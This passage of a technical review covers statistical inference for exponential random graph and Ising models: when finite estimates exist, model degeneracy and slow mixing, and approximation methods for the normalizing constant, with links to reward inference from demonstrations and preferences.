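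Some data sets have statistics that no μ(θ) can match. The convex hull of the statistics is the smallest convex set containing s(y′) for every possible data set y′. For the ring it is the interval from −4 to 4. At any finite θ the model gives every data set some probability, so μ(θ) always lies strictly inside the hull. If s(y) is on the boundary, there is no finite estimate. The converse also holds, as Caimo and Friel (2018), in *Bayesian inference for exponential random graph models*, state: a finite estimate exists if and only if s(y) lies in the hull's relative interior. ("Relative" allows for a flat hull, which occurs when the statistics satisfy a linear constraint.)

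For a mixed ring, s(y) = 0 and the estimate is θ = 0. For a ring whose sites all match, s(y) = 4 and the likelihood e^(4θ)/Z(θ) rises toward 1/2 as θ grows but never reaches it.

Bogdan, Bosy and Skalski (2022) give a condition that is easier to check in *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs*. Suppose f, a combination of the statistics plus a constant, is zero for every observed data set, positive for at least one other, and never negative. Subtracting k·f from the log weights leaves the observed data's weight unchanged and lowers Z, so the likelihood rises with every increase in k and has no maximum. They prove that a finite estimate exists whenever there is no such f, and show that linear programming can search for such an f.

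Small networks often have no finite estimate. In a model with edges and two-stars, for example, networks on three people have 0, 1, 2 or 3 edges and, respectively, 0, 0, 1 or 3 two-stars. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) are the corners of a quadrilateral, so no single three-person network gives a finite estimate. Two independent observations, one with a single edge and one complete, do give one, because their average lies inside the quadrilateral.

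A proper prior always gives a proper posterior here, since the likelihood never exceeds one. A result on priors in the National Research Council chapter implies that a flat prior gives a proper posterior only if s(y) is in the interior of the hull. When all sites in the ring match, the likelihood levels off at 1/2 as θ grows, so its integral over θ is infinite. If the prior is proper but wide, it determines how large the inferred θ is.

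A model can become degenerate as μ(θ) approaches the boundary of the hull, because its probability concentrates on data sets that lie there. It can also be degenerate when μ(θ) is well inside the hull, if it divides its probability between two extremes.

### A network model with two densities

Write the edge and two-star model for n people as

p(y) ∝ exp(2b₁ · edges + 2b₂ · two-stars/(n − 2)).

Dividing by n − 2 keeps the two terms comparable in size as the network grows. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2011), in *Estimating and understanding exponential random graph models*, divide by n, which has the same limit. They prove that for large n, (log Z)/n² approaches the maximum over densities u between 0 and 1 of

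b₁u + b₂u² + ½h(u), where h(u) = −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u).

The first two terms are the log weight of a typical network with density u, divided by n². The last term is the logarithm of the number of networks with that density, also divided by n². A density can therefore maximize the formula because its networks have high weights or because there are many of them. Nearly all the probability is on networks that resemble an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which each tie is present independently with the same probability, at a density that maximizes the formula. The proof covers only dense networks, in which the number of ties grows in proportion to n². Chatterjee and Diaconis report calculations by Handcock and David Hunter suggesting that their general formula for Z is a good approximation even at n = 20.

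Now set b₁ = −1.5 and b₂ = 1.5. The slope of the formula is zero when

2u − 1 = tanh(1.5(2u − 1)),

which has the solutions u = 0.071, 0.5 and 0.929. The formula equals 0.029 at the two outer solutions and −0.028 at 0.5. With 100 people, that difference multiplied by n² makes networks with density near 0.5 less probable by a factor of about 10^250. Yet the average density is exactly 0.5, because swapping every tie with every non-tie leaves a network's probability unchanged when b₁ = −b₂.

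A small change in scaling upsets the balance between the two densities. Dividing the two-star count by 100 instead of 98 reduces that term by 2%, but it makes sparse networks more than 10^100 times as probable as dense ones. Winstein (2026), in *Wasserstein distances between ERGMs and Erdős–Rényi models*, attributes the equal weights of the two densities to symmetry. That symmetry is exact only if the edge coefficient and the scaling match in this way. Winstein says it is an open problem how the weights divide in models other than the two-star model.

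A phase transition is a jump in the typical outcome as a parameter changes smoothly. With b₁ fixed at −1.5, the density increases from 0.047 to 0.071 as b₂ rises from zero toward 1.5, then jumps to 0.929, so no value of b₂ gives large networks of intermediate density. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for edges and triangles, which they describe as the first rigorous proof of degeneracy in these models. With an edge coefficient of −5, the density is below about 0.007 or above 0.9, depending on the triangle coefficient. A strongly negative triangle coefficient produces a different extreme, in which people split into two equal groups with ties only between the groups.

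A finite estimate can still produce the wrong kind of network. Suppose that in a large network half the people have ties to 72% of the others and half have ties to 28%. The overall density is 0.5, and 30% of possible two-stars are present. Solving the large-network formula for these two averages gives b₂ ≈ 1.08 and b₁ ≈ −1.08. The fitted model matches both statistics on average, but it replaces the variation between people with variation between networks. In each simulated network, either nearly everyone has ties to about 72% of the others or nearly everyone has ties to about 28%.

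In 2011, Michael Schweinberger traced such behaviour in discrete exponential families to unstable statistics, whose largest possible value grows faster than the number of variables. A network of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible ties but up to n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 two-stars. If the coefficient on the raw count stays fixed, a single tie can change the log weight by more as n grows. With 16 people and a two-star coefficient of 0.35, the odds of a tie are about 18,000 times higher when everyone else has ties to both people than when neither has any other tie. The Ising statistic is stable, because flipping a site changes it by at most 8, however large the lattice. The two-dimensional Ising model still has a phase transition at θ ≈ 0.44, close to the 0.43 at which Park and Haran found double MH biased.

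### Slow mixing between wells, fast mixing within them

Bhamidi, Bresler and Sly (2008), in *Mixing time of exponential random graphs*, work out how long a Markov chain needs to simulate such models when the coefficients on triangles, two-stars and similar features are positive. Suppose every tie is currently present with probability u. The chain redraws a tie as present with probability φ(u), which in the two-star model is

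φ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−2b₁ − 4b₂u)).

A density u persists if φ(u) = u and the slope of φ there is below 1. If φ has only one fixed point and the slope there is below 1, the chain mixes in a number of steps proportional to n² log n. If two or more densities persist, mixing takes time exponential in n for any chain that changes fewer than order n ties per step. With coefficients −1.5 and 1.5, the densities 0.071 and 0.929 both persist.

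They also prove that where mixing is fast, any fixed set of ties becomes independent as n grows. In a large network from this range, a triangle coefficient therefore mostly changes the density. This result applies to dense networks with scaled coefficients, so triangle terms may still have an effect in a network of 16 people.

Each persistent density has a metastable well, a set of networks that the chain takes a very long time to leave. Bresler, Nagaraj and Nichani proved in 2024 that the chain mixes quickly within a well if it starts from an Erdős–Rényi graph of the right density. *Concentration via Metastable Mixing* (Winstein, 2025) uses this result to bound how much the statistics vary within a well. The 2026 paper measures how far networks in a well are from networks with independent ties. When the two kinds of network are matched as closely as possible, they differ on average in a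 number of ties proportional to n^(3/2). This is a vanishing share of all pairs, but enough to tell the two models apart with near certainty in a large network.

Fast mixing within a well makes an inner chain look more reliable than it is. If the observed network is sparse and the chain starts there, its averages may stabilize quickly even though it never reaches the dense well. The exchange ratio then compares the data only with networks from the sparse well. The resulting posterior approximates that of a model restricted to sparse networks, but simulating the full model at the same parameters could still produce a nearly complete network.

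Fixing the number of ties removes this instability. Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mixing Time of Conditional Two Star Exponential Random Graphs*, show that with exactly half the possible ties present, the two-star model resembles an Erdős–Rényi graph for b₂ up to 2, compared with 1 without the restriction. At b₂ = 1.5, the restricted model therefore produces homogeneous networks of density 0.5, which the unrestricted model almost never does. Their sampler deletes one tie and adds another at each step. They prove fast metastable mixing at this density for b₂ below 0.5 and conjecture it up to 2. However, the density is usually a result of the social process under study, so an analyst can't assume it in advance, a drawback the National Research Council chapter notes for an earlier method of this kind.

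### The Florentine business network

Caimo and Friel show how degeneracy affects estimation in the network of Florentine business ties from around 1430. Park and Haran analysed the same network with four parameters, but Caimo and Friel's model has only two, the coefficients on the unscaled counts of edges and two-stars.

They first tried pseudolikelihood, then Geyer and Thompson's Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, using networks simulated at the pseudolikelihood estimate. Most of these simulated networks were complete, although the real network is sparse.

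For the exchange algorithm, they gave each coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 30 and ran the outer chain for 30,000 iterations. Each inner chain started at the observed network. They repeated the analysis with three different inner-chain lengths.

| Method | Edges | Two-stars | Two-star value above which dense networks are favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudolikelihood | −3.39 (0.70) | 0.35 (0.14) | 0.24 |
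| Monte Carlo maximum likelihood | −3.39 (21.69) | 0.30 (0.79) | 0.24 |
| Exchange, 500 inner steps | −2.43 (0.52) | 0.11 (0.12) | 0.17 |
| Exchange, 1,000 inner steps | −2.42 (0.51) | 0.11 (0.11) | 0.17 |
| Exchange, 5,000 inner steps | −2.43 (0.51) | 0.10 (0.12) | 0.17 |

Brackets give standard errors for the first two methods and posterior standard deviations for the exchange algorithm. The last column follows from the symmetry between ties and non-ties. With 16 families, swapping all ties and non-ties leaves a network's probability unchanged when the two-star coefficient equals minus the edge coefficient divided by 14. Both likelihood-based estimates are above that value, and the exchange estimates are below it.

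Comparing the probabilities of the complete and empty networks confirms the difference. The complete network has 120 ties and 1,680 two-stars. At the pseudolikelihood estimate, its log weight is −3.39 × 120 + 0.35 × 1,680 = 181 and the empty network's is 0, so the complete network is about 10^79 times as probable. At the exchange estimates of −2.43 and 0.11, the empty network is about 10^46 times as probable as the complete one.

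The standard errors of 21.69 and 0.79 show that the Monte Carlo method failed. According to the National Research Council chapter, this can happen even when the true maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because the Monte Carlo estimate exists only if the observed statistics lie inside the convex hull of the simulated ones. If nearly all the simulated networks are complete, that hull may not contain the statistics of a sparse network. Caimo and Friel found that the approximate likelihood had no maximum when they simulated at the pseudolikelihood estimate, and that (0, 0) looked like a better starting value.

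The exchange algorithm simulates a new network at each proposed parameter value, so it doesn't depend on one good starting value. Twelve chains started from widely separated values all moved quickly to the same region. The algorithm often generated networks that were almost empty or almost complete, but for most of the proposals it accepted, the simulated network was close to the observed one. If the chain is at the exchange estimates, proposes the pseudolikelihood estimate and draws the complete network, the acceptance ratio is below 10^−100.

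The agreement across inner lengths is good evidence in this example. There are 120 pairs of families, so 500 steps propose about four changes per pair and 5,000 propose about 42. These inner chains all start at the sparse observed network and could in principle have missed a dense well, but the Monte Carlo simulations reached complete networks, which suggests that a chain can cross between wells when there are only 16 families. The same agreement would be much weaker evidence for a network of several hundred people, where crossing may take exponentially longer.

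### Geometrically weighted statistics

The usual remedy is to change the model's statistics. Slides from SISMID (2025), a summer institute on infectious-disease modeling, reproduce Handcock's map of the edge and two-star model, which shows that reasonable networks are common only near coefficients of (0, 0), where there is little structure to study. The slides recommend avoiding raw star and triangle counts.

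Snijders, Pattison and colleagues, in *New Specifications*, argued that existing models often described real networks poorly and proposed alternatives. One of these, in the form Caimo and Friel use, counts shared partners with diminishing weights:

v(y) = e^φ Σ_i [1 − (1 − e^(−φ))^i] · EP_i(y).

EP_i(y) is the number of ties whose two people share exactly i partners, and φ sets how fast the weight falls with each additional shared partner. At φ = 0.8, the first shared partner of a tie adds 1, the second adds 0.55 and the third adds 0.30. A tie never contributes more than 2.23, so v(y) grows no faster than the number of ties. A triangle count instead gives every additional shared partner the same weight.

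Caimo and Friel fitted a model to a network of 62 dolphins, using this statistic and a similar one for the number of ties each dolphin has. The pseudolikelihood and Monte Carlo estimates were close to the posterior means. For a model with raw star and triangle counts, fitted to a synthetic 20-node network, pseudolikelihood had again led to mostly complete networks. The comparison isn't controlled, since the networks differ as well as the statistics. *Goodness of Fit of Social Network Models* (2008) gives more direct evidence because it compares models on the same data. In school friendship networks, including one of 2,209 students, adding geometrically weighted statistics greatly improved the fit.

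The weights limit the total, but a single tie can still have a large effect. Suppose two strangers each know everyone else, and none of the others know each other. If the two become friends, each of their 2(n − 2) existing ties gains its first shared partner, so v(y) rises by at least 2(n − 2). The analyst also has to choose or estimate φ, and the coefficient on v(y) is harder to interpret than a coefficient on the number of triangles.

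Stivala, Wang and Lomi (2025), in *Improving exponential-family random graph models for bipartite networks*, found more serious problems in networks that link people to groups. Such networks contain no triangles, so the smallest closed structure is a four-cycle, in which two people belong to the same two groups. The standard weighted statistic also counts simple two-step paths. One person who belongs to nine groups adds 36 to it without creating any four-cycles, while a four-cycle adds only 1.5. Eight of the published models they surveyed fit four-cycles poorly, and at least five of those eight already included a statistic of this type. Stivala and colleagues first tried removing the two-step paths from the formula, but this made the model more prone to degeneracy. Their second statistic, based directly on four-cycles, was less prone to it.

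### Infinite estimates in reward inference

The theorem on finite estimates applies directly to a linear reward, with the feature totals Φ(ξ) as the sufficient statistics. Suppose every demonstration is perfectly optimal for some reward θ*, and not all trajectories are equally good under it. Start from any θ and add k times θ*. The slope of the log-likelihood in k is β times the sum, over demonstrations, of

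θ*·Φ(ξ_i) − E[θ*·Φ(ξ)].

The first term is the largest value any trajectory can reach, and the second is an average below that maximum, so the slope is always positive and no finite θ maximizes the likelihood. Geometrically, the average of the demonstrated feature totals lies on the boundary of the feature hull. Conversely, for a finite set of trajectories, the estimate is finite unless some linear reward makes all the demonstrations optimal without making every trajectory optimal. Adding features can't restore a finite estimate, because the old θ* is still available with zero weight on the new features.

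With β = 1, the robot passes an obstacle on the left with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ). If nine of ten demonstrations go left, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If all ten go left, it is infinite. A normal prior with mean zero makes the posterior finite, but its peak is at θ = 1.6 if the prior has standard deviation 1 and at 5.2 if it has standard deviation 10. The demonstrations establish that the person prefers the left, but the estimated strength of that preference depends largely on the prior.

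Pairwise comparisons behave the same way. In a Bradley–Terry model with reward θ·Φ, let Δ_i be the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one. No finite estimate exists if some θ* satisfies θ*·Δ_i ≥ 0 for every comparison and θ*·Δ_i > 0 for at least one. This is called separation, and Geyer (2023) covers it alongside degeneracy in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*. The simplest case is a single comparison, whose likelihood σ(r₁ − r₂) approaches one only as r₁ − r₂ goes to infinity. Bogdan and colleagues describe the same case as one success in one trial. A linear program can detect separation by searching for θ* among vectors with bounded entries. Unlike the check for demonstrations, this check doesn't need to consider options that nobody compared.

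Flexible reward models make separation more likely. If the reward can take any value for each response and each response appears in only one comparison, the data are always separable. Direct preference optimization then has no finite optimum for any β, because the likelihood keeps rising as the rejected response becomes less probable relative to the preferred one. Normalizing over all responses, as Hong and colleagues do, can still leave some rewards infinite. Bogdan and colleagues prove that an unrestricted model on a finite set has a finite estimate only if every possible outcome appears in the sample. The best-fitting distribution is unique, but it gives unseen responses probability zero, which corresponds to a reward of minus infinity. In practice, a prior, a penalty on large rewards or early stopping keeps the values finite, and that choice affects the size of the inferred rewards.

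A concentrated distribution can be accurate in a model of human choice. Real social networks are almost never complete, but a skilled person may choose the best route nearly every time, as in the Boltzmann-rational model with large β. *Colorful Exponential Random Graph Models* (Bhattacharya, Dionigi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for large networks with several types of tie. As one coefficient goes to infinity, the networks approach those that maximize the corresponding statistic, and the remaining terms and the number of available networks together determine which of these maximizers they approach.

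If the number of possible responses is finite, the probabilities in a reward-tilted policy change smoothly with β, though the change can be steep even at moderate β. Suppose a group of responses has total probability e^(−100) under the reference model and a reward of 100, while all other responses have reward 0. The group's log odds under the tilted policy are −100 + 100/β, so its probability rises from 10% to 90% as 1/β increases from 0.978 to 1.022. This resembles the jump in density in the two-star model, but it depends on an extremely rare group of responses with an extremely high reward. The theorems of Chatterjee and Diaconis concern large dense networks and don't establish that language models or people produce such conditions, so phase transitions remain only an analogy for reward-tilted policies.

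## Approximating or avoiding the constant

The exchange algorithm and its approximations simulate new data at every proposed θ, which is slow, and unreliable near a phase transition. Other methods replace the likelihood with something easier to compute, estimate Z(θ) separately, or narrow the inference problem so that Z(θ) cancels. Most of them sample from a distribution other than the exact posterior.

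### Pseudolikelihood

Besag's pseudolikelihood multiplies together the probability of each variable given all the others:

PL(y | θ) = Π_i p(y_i | all other y_j, θ).

Each factor of the pseudolikelihood needs normalizing only over the values of one variable. In the ring, a site whose neighbours are both +1 is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4θ)). In a network, the log odds of a tie are θ times the change in the statistics when that tie is added. The network's pseudolikelihood is therefore the likelihood of an ordinary logistic regression with one row for each pair of people, so it is quick to evaluate at a new θ.

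However, the product is not a probability distribution over data sets, because at θ = 0.5 the pseudolikelihoods of the 16 possible rings add up to 1.66 rather than 1. The log pseudolikelihood also counts each neighbouring pair twice, once from each end. The table gives the posterior probability of θ = 0.5 against θ = 0, with equal prior probabilities.

| Observed ring | Exact | Pseudolikelihood |
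|---|---|---|
| All sites match | 0.814 | 0.906 |
| One site differs from the other three | 0.372 | 0.296 |
| Two adjacent +1s and two adjacent −1s | 0.372 | 0.500 |
| Signs alternate | 0.074 | 0.003 |

The middle two rings have the same sufficient statistic, s(y) = 0, so they give the same exact posterior, but their pseudolikelihoods differ. In the ring with two adjacent +1s, every site has one neighbour of each sign, so every factor of the pseudolikelihood is 1/2 at any θ and the resulting posterior equals the prior.

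With many independent rings, the pseudolikelihood posterior peaks close to the true θ, because the average slope of the log pseudolikelihood is zero there. But the posterior is too narrow. For K rings at θ = 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.46/√K, while its peak varies from one data set to another by about 0.55/√K. With a single strongly dependent network, the peak may also be far from the true value.

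### Correcting the mode, curvature and magnitude

Bouranis, Friel and Maire (2015), in *Efficient Bayesian inference for exponential random graph models by correcting the pseudo-posterior*, keep the speed of pseudolikelihood and repair its answer afterwards:

1. Sample θ from the pseudolikelihood posterior, which peaks at θ_PL.
2. Find the peak θ* of the true posterior by repeatedly simulating networks and moving θ along the estimated slope.
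3. Estimate the true posterior's curvature at θ* from the covariance of the simulated statistics.
4. Replace each draw θ by θ* + V(θ − θ_PL), where the matrix V makes the curvatures match. With one parameter, V is the ratio of the two posteriors' widths.

The test used a network of 1,177 European cities and the 1,417 roads between them, with edges and two-stars as statistics. Distances in the table are total variation distances from a run of approximate exchange with 500,000 inner steps. Brackets give posterior standard deviations.

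| Method | Edges | Two-stars | Distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudolikelihood | −4.496 (0.089) | −0.388 (0.021) | 0.753 | 14 |
| Pseudolikelihood, corrected | −4.840 (0.127) | −0.311 (0.029) | 0.028 | 35 |
| Approximate exchange, 10,000 inner steps | −4.846 (0.133) | −0.305 (0.030) | 0.029 | 175 |

Pseudolikelihood understated the uncertainty here, but it can also overstate it. In a friendship network of 205 students, its standard deviation for one school-grade effect was 0.281 before correction and 0.219 after, compared with 0.221 in the reference run. The correction took 29 seconds, while the reference run took 11 hours. Even the reference run may not have converged, since its coefficient for shared friends was 0.951 with 100,000 inner steps and 0.885 with 500,000.

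The correction still depends on simulation at θ*, so if the inner chain got stuck in one well, the correction would have the wrong peak and curvature. It also matches the true posterior only near the peak, so a shift and a stretch would not be enough for a posterior with two peaks.

Models are usually compared by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the evidence p(y) under one model to the evidence under the other. This requires a further correction, because shifting and stretching a sample does not change the evidence. In *Bayesian model selection for exponential random graph models via adjusted pseudolikelihoods*, Bouranis, Friel and Maire (2017) therefore adjust the pseudolikelihood function itself and multiply it by a constant C, chosen so that the adjusted function equals the true likelihood at the maximum-likelihood estimate. This requires estimating Z once per model, before sampling begins.

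Their example tests whether a model of a friendship network of 50 teenage girls improves with a term for friends who share the same smoking and drug habits. The Bayes factor for including the term was 0.32 with plain pseudolikelihood, 1.13 with the full correction, and 1.19 with a much slower simulation method. The correction changed the direction of the evidence, although a factor so close to 1 is hardly evidence at all. The corrected method took 28 minutes, compared with nearly 50 hours for the slower one. The correction made little difference in a karate-club network, where plain pseudolikelihood gave 14.1 and the corrected version 15.8. Bouranis and colleagues warn that an analyst can't know in advance whether the correction will matter.

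### Reweighting simulations from one reference value

Geyer and Thompson's Monte Carlo likelihood estimates how Z changes with θ from data sets x₁, …, x_N simulated at a single reference value θ₀:

Z(θ)/Z(θ₀) ≈ (1/N) Σ exp((θ − θ₀)·s(x_i)).

The estimate is unbiased if the draws are exact. Its precision depends on how far θ is from θ₀. A variance formula in Chen and colleagues gives the relative variance of a single term as

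Z(2θ − θ₀)·Z(θ₀)/Z(θ)² − 1.

For one ring with θ₀ = 0 and θ = 0.5, the relative variance per draw is 1.65, so a few hundred draws are plenty. For 75 separate rings (300 sites in total), it is 2.65^75 − 1, or about 6 × 10^31. Moving the reference to θ₀ = 0.45 reduces the relative variance for all 75 rings to 1.2.

The program can therefore split a long distance into short ones by simulating at a series of intermediate values and multiplying the estimated ratios between neighbouring values. Bouranis and colleagues used 500 intermediate values and 1,500 simulated networks at each to estimate a single Z. This much simulation is practical once per model but not at every step of a Markov chain.

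Far from θ₀, the most extreme simulated data set dominates the sum, and the approximate likelihood may have no maximum, as happened with the Florentine business network. A sampler that uses the same N draws throughout converges to prior × f(y; θ)/Ẑ(θ), where Ẑ is the estimate of Z, so running it longer doesn't correct errors in Ẑ.

### Why an unbiased estimate of Z gives a biased likelihood

Drawing new simulations for every θ doesn't remove the problem, because the likelihood contains 1/Z. The curve 1/x lies above its tangent at Z, so for any positive estimate

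1/Ẑ ≥ 1/Z − (Ẑ − Z)/Z².

If Ẑ is a positive, unbiased estimate of Z, then E[1/Ẑ] ≥ 1/Z, because 1/x is convex for positive x. For small errors, the average of 1/Ẑ is too large by a factor of about 1 + v, where v is the relative variance of Ẑ. This factor would cancel if it were the same for every θ, but in practice v is largest at values of θ for which the simulations rarely produce the outcomes that contribute most to Z, so those values look too likely.

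For the ring, Z(0) is known to be 16. Suppose a program draws one ring uniformly at random and estimates Z(0.5) as Ẑ = 16·e^(0.5·s). The estimate is 118, 16 or 2.2, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, and its average is 27.05, the true value of Z(0.5). But the average of 1/Ẑ is 0.106, while 1/Z(0.5) is 0.037. Using 0.106 in place of 0.037 raises the posterior probability of θ = 0.5 for a mixed ring from 0.372 to 0.628, which reverses the conclusion.

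More draws reduce the bias, but it can remain large when a rare outcome has a very large weight. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 has a weight of a million under θ and all the others have weight 1. The average weight is about 1,001. A sample of 100 misses the rare outcome 90% of the time. When it does, the estimated average is 1, and the estimated likelihood is about 1,000 times too high.

Having K independent observations makes this worse because the likelihood contains 1/Z^K, so the inflation factor becomes roughly 1 + vK(K + 1)/2. A 5% error in Ẑ has little effect with one observation, but with 20 it inflates the average likelihood by more than half.

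### Russian roulette

To target the exact posterior, a sampler needs an unbiased estimate of 1/Z itself. Pseudo-marginal Metropolis–Hastings uses such an estimate in the likelihood and reuses it for the current θ until the chain moves. If the estimates are never negative, the long-run distribution of θ is exactly the posterior. This is because the chain is an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings chain on θ and the random numbers used in the estimate, and averaging over those numbers recovers the true likelihood.

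One could draw data sets from the model at θ and average q(x)/f(x; θ), where q is any normalized distribution over data sets. That average is unbiased for 1/Z, but as Lyne and colleagues point out, anyone who can draw exactly from the model can use the exchange algorithm. They start instead from unbiased estimates of Z and an infinite series. For any number A > Z/2,

1/Z = (1/A)·[1 + (1 − Z/A) + (1 − Z/A)² + …].

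For the ring at θ = 0.5, with A = 40, the bracket is 1 + 0.324 + 0.105 + …, and dividing its sum by A gives 1/27.05. The program replaces each factor (1 − Z/A) with (1 − Ẑ_i/A), using a separate estimate each time. It can't add infinitely many terms, so after each one it randomly stops or continues, a method physicists call Russian roulette. It divides term k by the probability of reaching that term, which compensates for runs that stopped earlier.

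The result is unbiased, given suitable conditions on the variance, but it may be negative. If the uniformly drawn ring has four matching sites, Ẑ is 118 and the factor is −1.96. Lyne and colleagues run the chain on the absolute value of the estimate and record its sign σ_i. They then estimate the posterior mean of any quantity h as

Σ h(θ_i)σ_i / Σ σ_i.

If 5% of the signs are negative, this increases the sampling error by roughly 11%. If 45% are negative, the increase is about tenfold.

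No tight upper bound on Z was available for the 10 by 10 Ising lattice, so the estimates came from a different series, built from successively better estimates of 1/Z. About 5% of them were negative. The posterior mean was 0.2004, against 0.2008 from a chain that computed Z exactly. For the chain using these estimates, 10,000 steps were equivalent to about 2,500 independent draws, compared with 1,700 for exact exchange, though each step took more computation.

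The method failed on 173,405 satellite measurements of ozone, where the quantity that was hard to compute was the determinant of a very large matrix. The numerical solvers could not produce a truly unbiased estimate of its logarithm, and the estimates varied so much that the chain got stuck at single values for long periods.

### Estimates from the independence model

Chen and colleagues estimate Z without any Markov chain over data sets. Setting all the interactions in an Ising model to zero makes the variables independent, so the model's constant is a simple product and sampling from it is trivial. They draw N data sets from this independence model and average the ratio of each data set's weight under the full model to its weight under the independence model. This average estimates the ratio of the two models' constants.

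They build two samplers on this. One uses a random truncation and sign correction similar to Lyne and colleagues', and it targets the exact posterior. The other plugs the estimates directly into the acceptance ratio, so it targets only an approximation of the posterior. For bounded parameters, they prove that the plug-in chain stays within a constant divided by √N of the exact chain. With 100 variables, the exact-target sampler took 344 minutes to run 5,000 steps, compared with 89 for the plug-in sampler and 82 for exchange with an inner chain. The exact-target sampler still produced about three times as many effective draws per minute as exchange.

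The independence model is a fixed reference in Geyer and Thompson's sense and has the same weakness. For the 75 rings it is θ₀ = 0, which would require more than 10^31 draws. Chen and colleagues cite a result that in sparse models the number of draws need only grow in proportion to the number of variables. That can't hold at this interaction strength, even though each site has just two neighbours. Each added ring multiplies the second moment of the relative weight by 2.65, so the number of draws needed grows exponentially.

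Chen and colleagues also compared three samplers on 448 viewers' ratings of 50 films, classifying each estimated parameter as positive, negative or near zero. The exact-target and plug-in samplers agreed on 62% of the parameters, and each agreed with the exchange sampler on only about 55%. These results are another reason for caution, because at least two of the three samplers must have been some way from the exact posterior.

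### Generalized Bayes with a closed-form answer

Generalized Bayesian inference replaces the log-likelihood with another measure of fit. Given a loss L(θ), it defines

generalized posterior ∝ prior × exp(−λ·n·L(θ)),

where n is the number of observations and λ is a scale that the analyst must choose. Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues (2026), in *Conjugate Generalized Bayesian Inference for Discrete Doubly Intractable Problems*, choose a loss in which Z cancels. For each observed x and some similar outcomes x′, such as the same lattice with one site changed, the loss compares

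log[p(x′ | θ)/p(x | θ)] = θ·[s(x′) − s(x)]

with the logarithm of the corresponding ratio of frequencies in the data. It averages the squared differences. Since the model's log ratio is linear in θ, this is a least-squares problem, and with a normal prior the generalized posterior is a normal distribution whose mean and covariance have explicit formulas. No Markov chain is needed.

If 23 of 30 observations are 1 in the earlier model, where an observation is 1 with odds e^θ, the loss is (θ − ln(23/7))² plus a constant. With a flat prior, the generalized posterior is therefore centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate, 1.19. Its standard deviation is 0.13 if λ = 1, compared with about 0.43 for the ordinary posterior. Matching the ordinary posterior's standard deviation requires λ ≈ 0.09. Laplante and colleagues set λ by a procedure that aims for intervals with the correct coverage in repeated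 samples.

The reported speedups range from 10 to 6,000 times. The largest figure compares the new method with an earlier generalized Bayesian method whose running time went mostly to choosing its scale. In the same test, on 2,000 simulated counts, ordinary MCMC took 0.45 seconds for 1,000 draws and 2.25 seconds for 5,000, while the new method took 0.02 seconds, making it about 20 to 100 times faster. All three methods gave nearly the same credible regions.

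On a 171 by 171 map of Antarctic ice thickness, modeled with a Potts model, the new method took half a second and approximate exchange took more than 35 minutes. The new method's generalized posterior lay between the posteriors from exchange and pseudolikelihood. Laplante and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the model, which assumes equally strong interaction everywhere, although the map is visibly smoother in some places than in others. When a model is wrong, different losses lead to different parameter values, and the speed of a method doesn't show which values are preferable.

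The method also needs data with enough repetition to estimate frequencies. A single observation of a large lattice is enough, because the same small neighbourhoods recur at many sites. Ten robot trajectories in a continuous space contain no repeats, so their frequencies can't be estimated this way. Related losses for continuous data avoid Z by using the slope of the log density with respect to the data. But if an obstacle separates the paths on its left from those on its right, the slopes within each group don't depend on how often a person chooses each side, so they can't be used to estimate that preference.

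| Method | Distribution it samples in the long run |
|---|---|
| Pseudolikelihood | prior × PL(y \| θ) |
| Corrected pseudolikelihood | The same distribution, shifted and stretched to match the exact posterior near its peak |
| Monte Carlo likelihood with fixed draws | prior × f(y; θ)/Ẑ(θ) |
| Pseudo-marginal sampler using 1/Ẑ | prior × f(y; θ) × E[1/Ẑ(θ)] |
| Russian roulette | The exact posterior, after sign correction |
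| Independence model, exact-target version | The exact posterior, after sign correction |
| Independence model, plug-in version | An approximation that improves as N grows |
| Generalized Bayes | prior × exp(−λ·n·L(θ)) |

### Estimating Z over trajectories

Importance-sampled maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same plug-in estimate. A sampling policy generates trajectories ξ₁, …, ξ_N with known probabilities π(ξ_j), and the program estimates

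Ẑ(θ) = (1/N) Σ exp(β·R(ξ_j, θ))/π(ξ_j).

The bias derived above applies unchanged because the proof doesn't depend on what the outcomes are. A reward function looks too likely if it assigns high reward to trajectories that the policy rarely produces.

The obstacle example shows how large the error can be. Let θ be the reward for passing on the left, with β = 1, and suppose all ten demonstrations go left but all the sampled trajectories go right. Then Ẑ doesn't change with θ, and the estimated likelihood is proportional to e^(10θ). The exact likelihood is [e^θ/(1 + e^θ)]^10, which never exceeds 1. With a standard normal prior, the posterior would peak at θ = 10 instead of 1.6.

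Retraining the policy as θ changes keeps the reference close to the current parameter, much as intermediate values do in the lattice. This reduces the variance but leaves some bias at any finite N. Adding the demonstrations to the sampled set stops the likelihood from rising without limit and, with the right weights, leads to a method in which Z cancels.

### Contrasts with a finite set

Beigi and colleagues' way of avoiding Z for language models, asking which of several candidates is the observed outcome, works for other models too. If the other m candidates come from a known distribution q, the probability that outcome i is the observed one is

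[f(y_i; θ)/q(y_i)] / Σ_j [f(y_j; θ)/q(y_j)],

with the sum over the m + 1 candidates. The formula is exact for any m, so a small set doesn't cause plug-in bias. Binary noise-contrastive estimation is slightly different. It classifies each outcome separately as real or artificial, and usually treats log Z as one more number to fit.

Using the finite set loses information. For the ring at θ = 0.5, a contrast with one uniformly drawn ring retains about 22% of the information in the full likelihood, so intervals from many such contrasts are about twice as wide as those from the full likelihood. If outcomes drawn from q are very easy to tell from real ones, almost no information remains. A badly chosen reference therefore tends to leave the posterior wide, whereas in a plug-in estimate it can concentrate the posterior around a wrong value.

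The program discards information when it considers only a few alternatives to a demonstration, because the person could have chosen any trajectory. Human comparisons between two trajectories avoid this loss, since the person had only those two options.

### Per-step likelihoods

Many methods score a demonstration by multiplying the probabilities of its individual actions:

P(actions | θ) = Π_t π_θ(a_t | state at time t).

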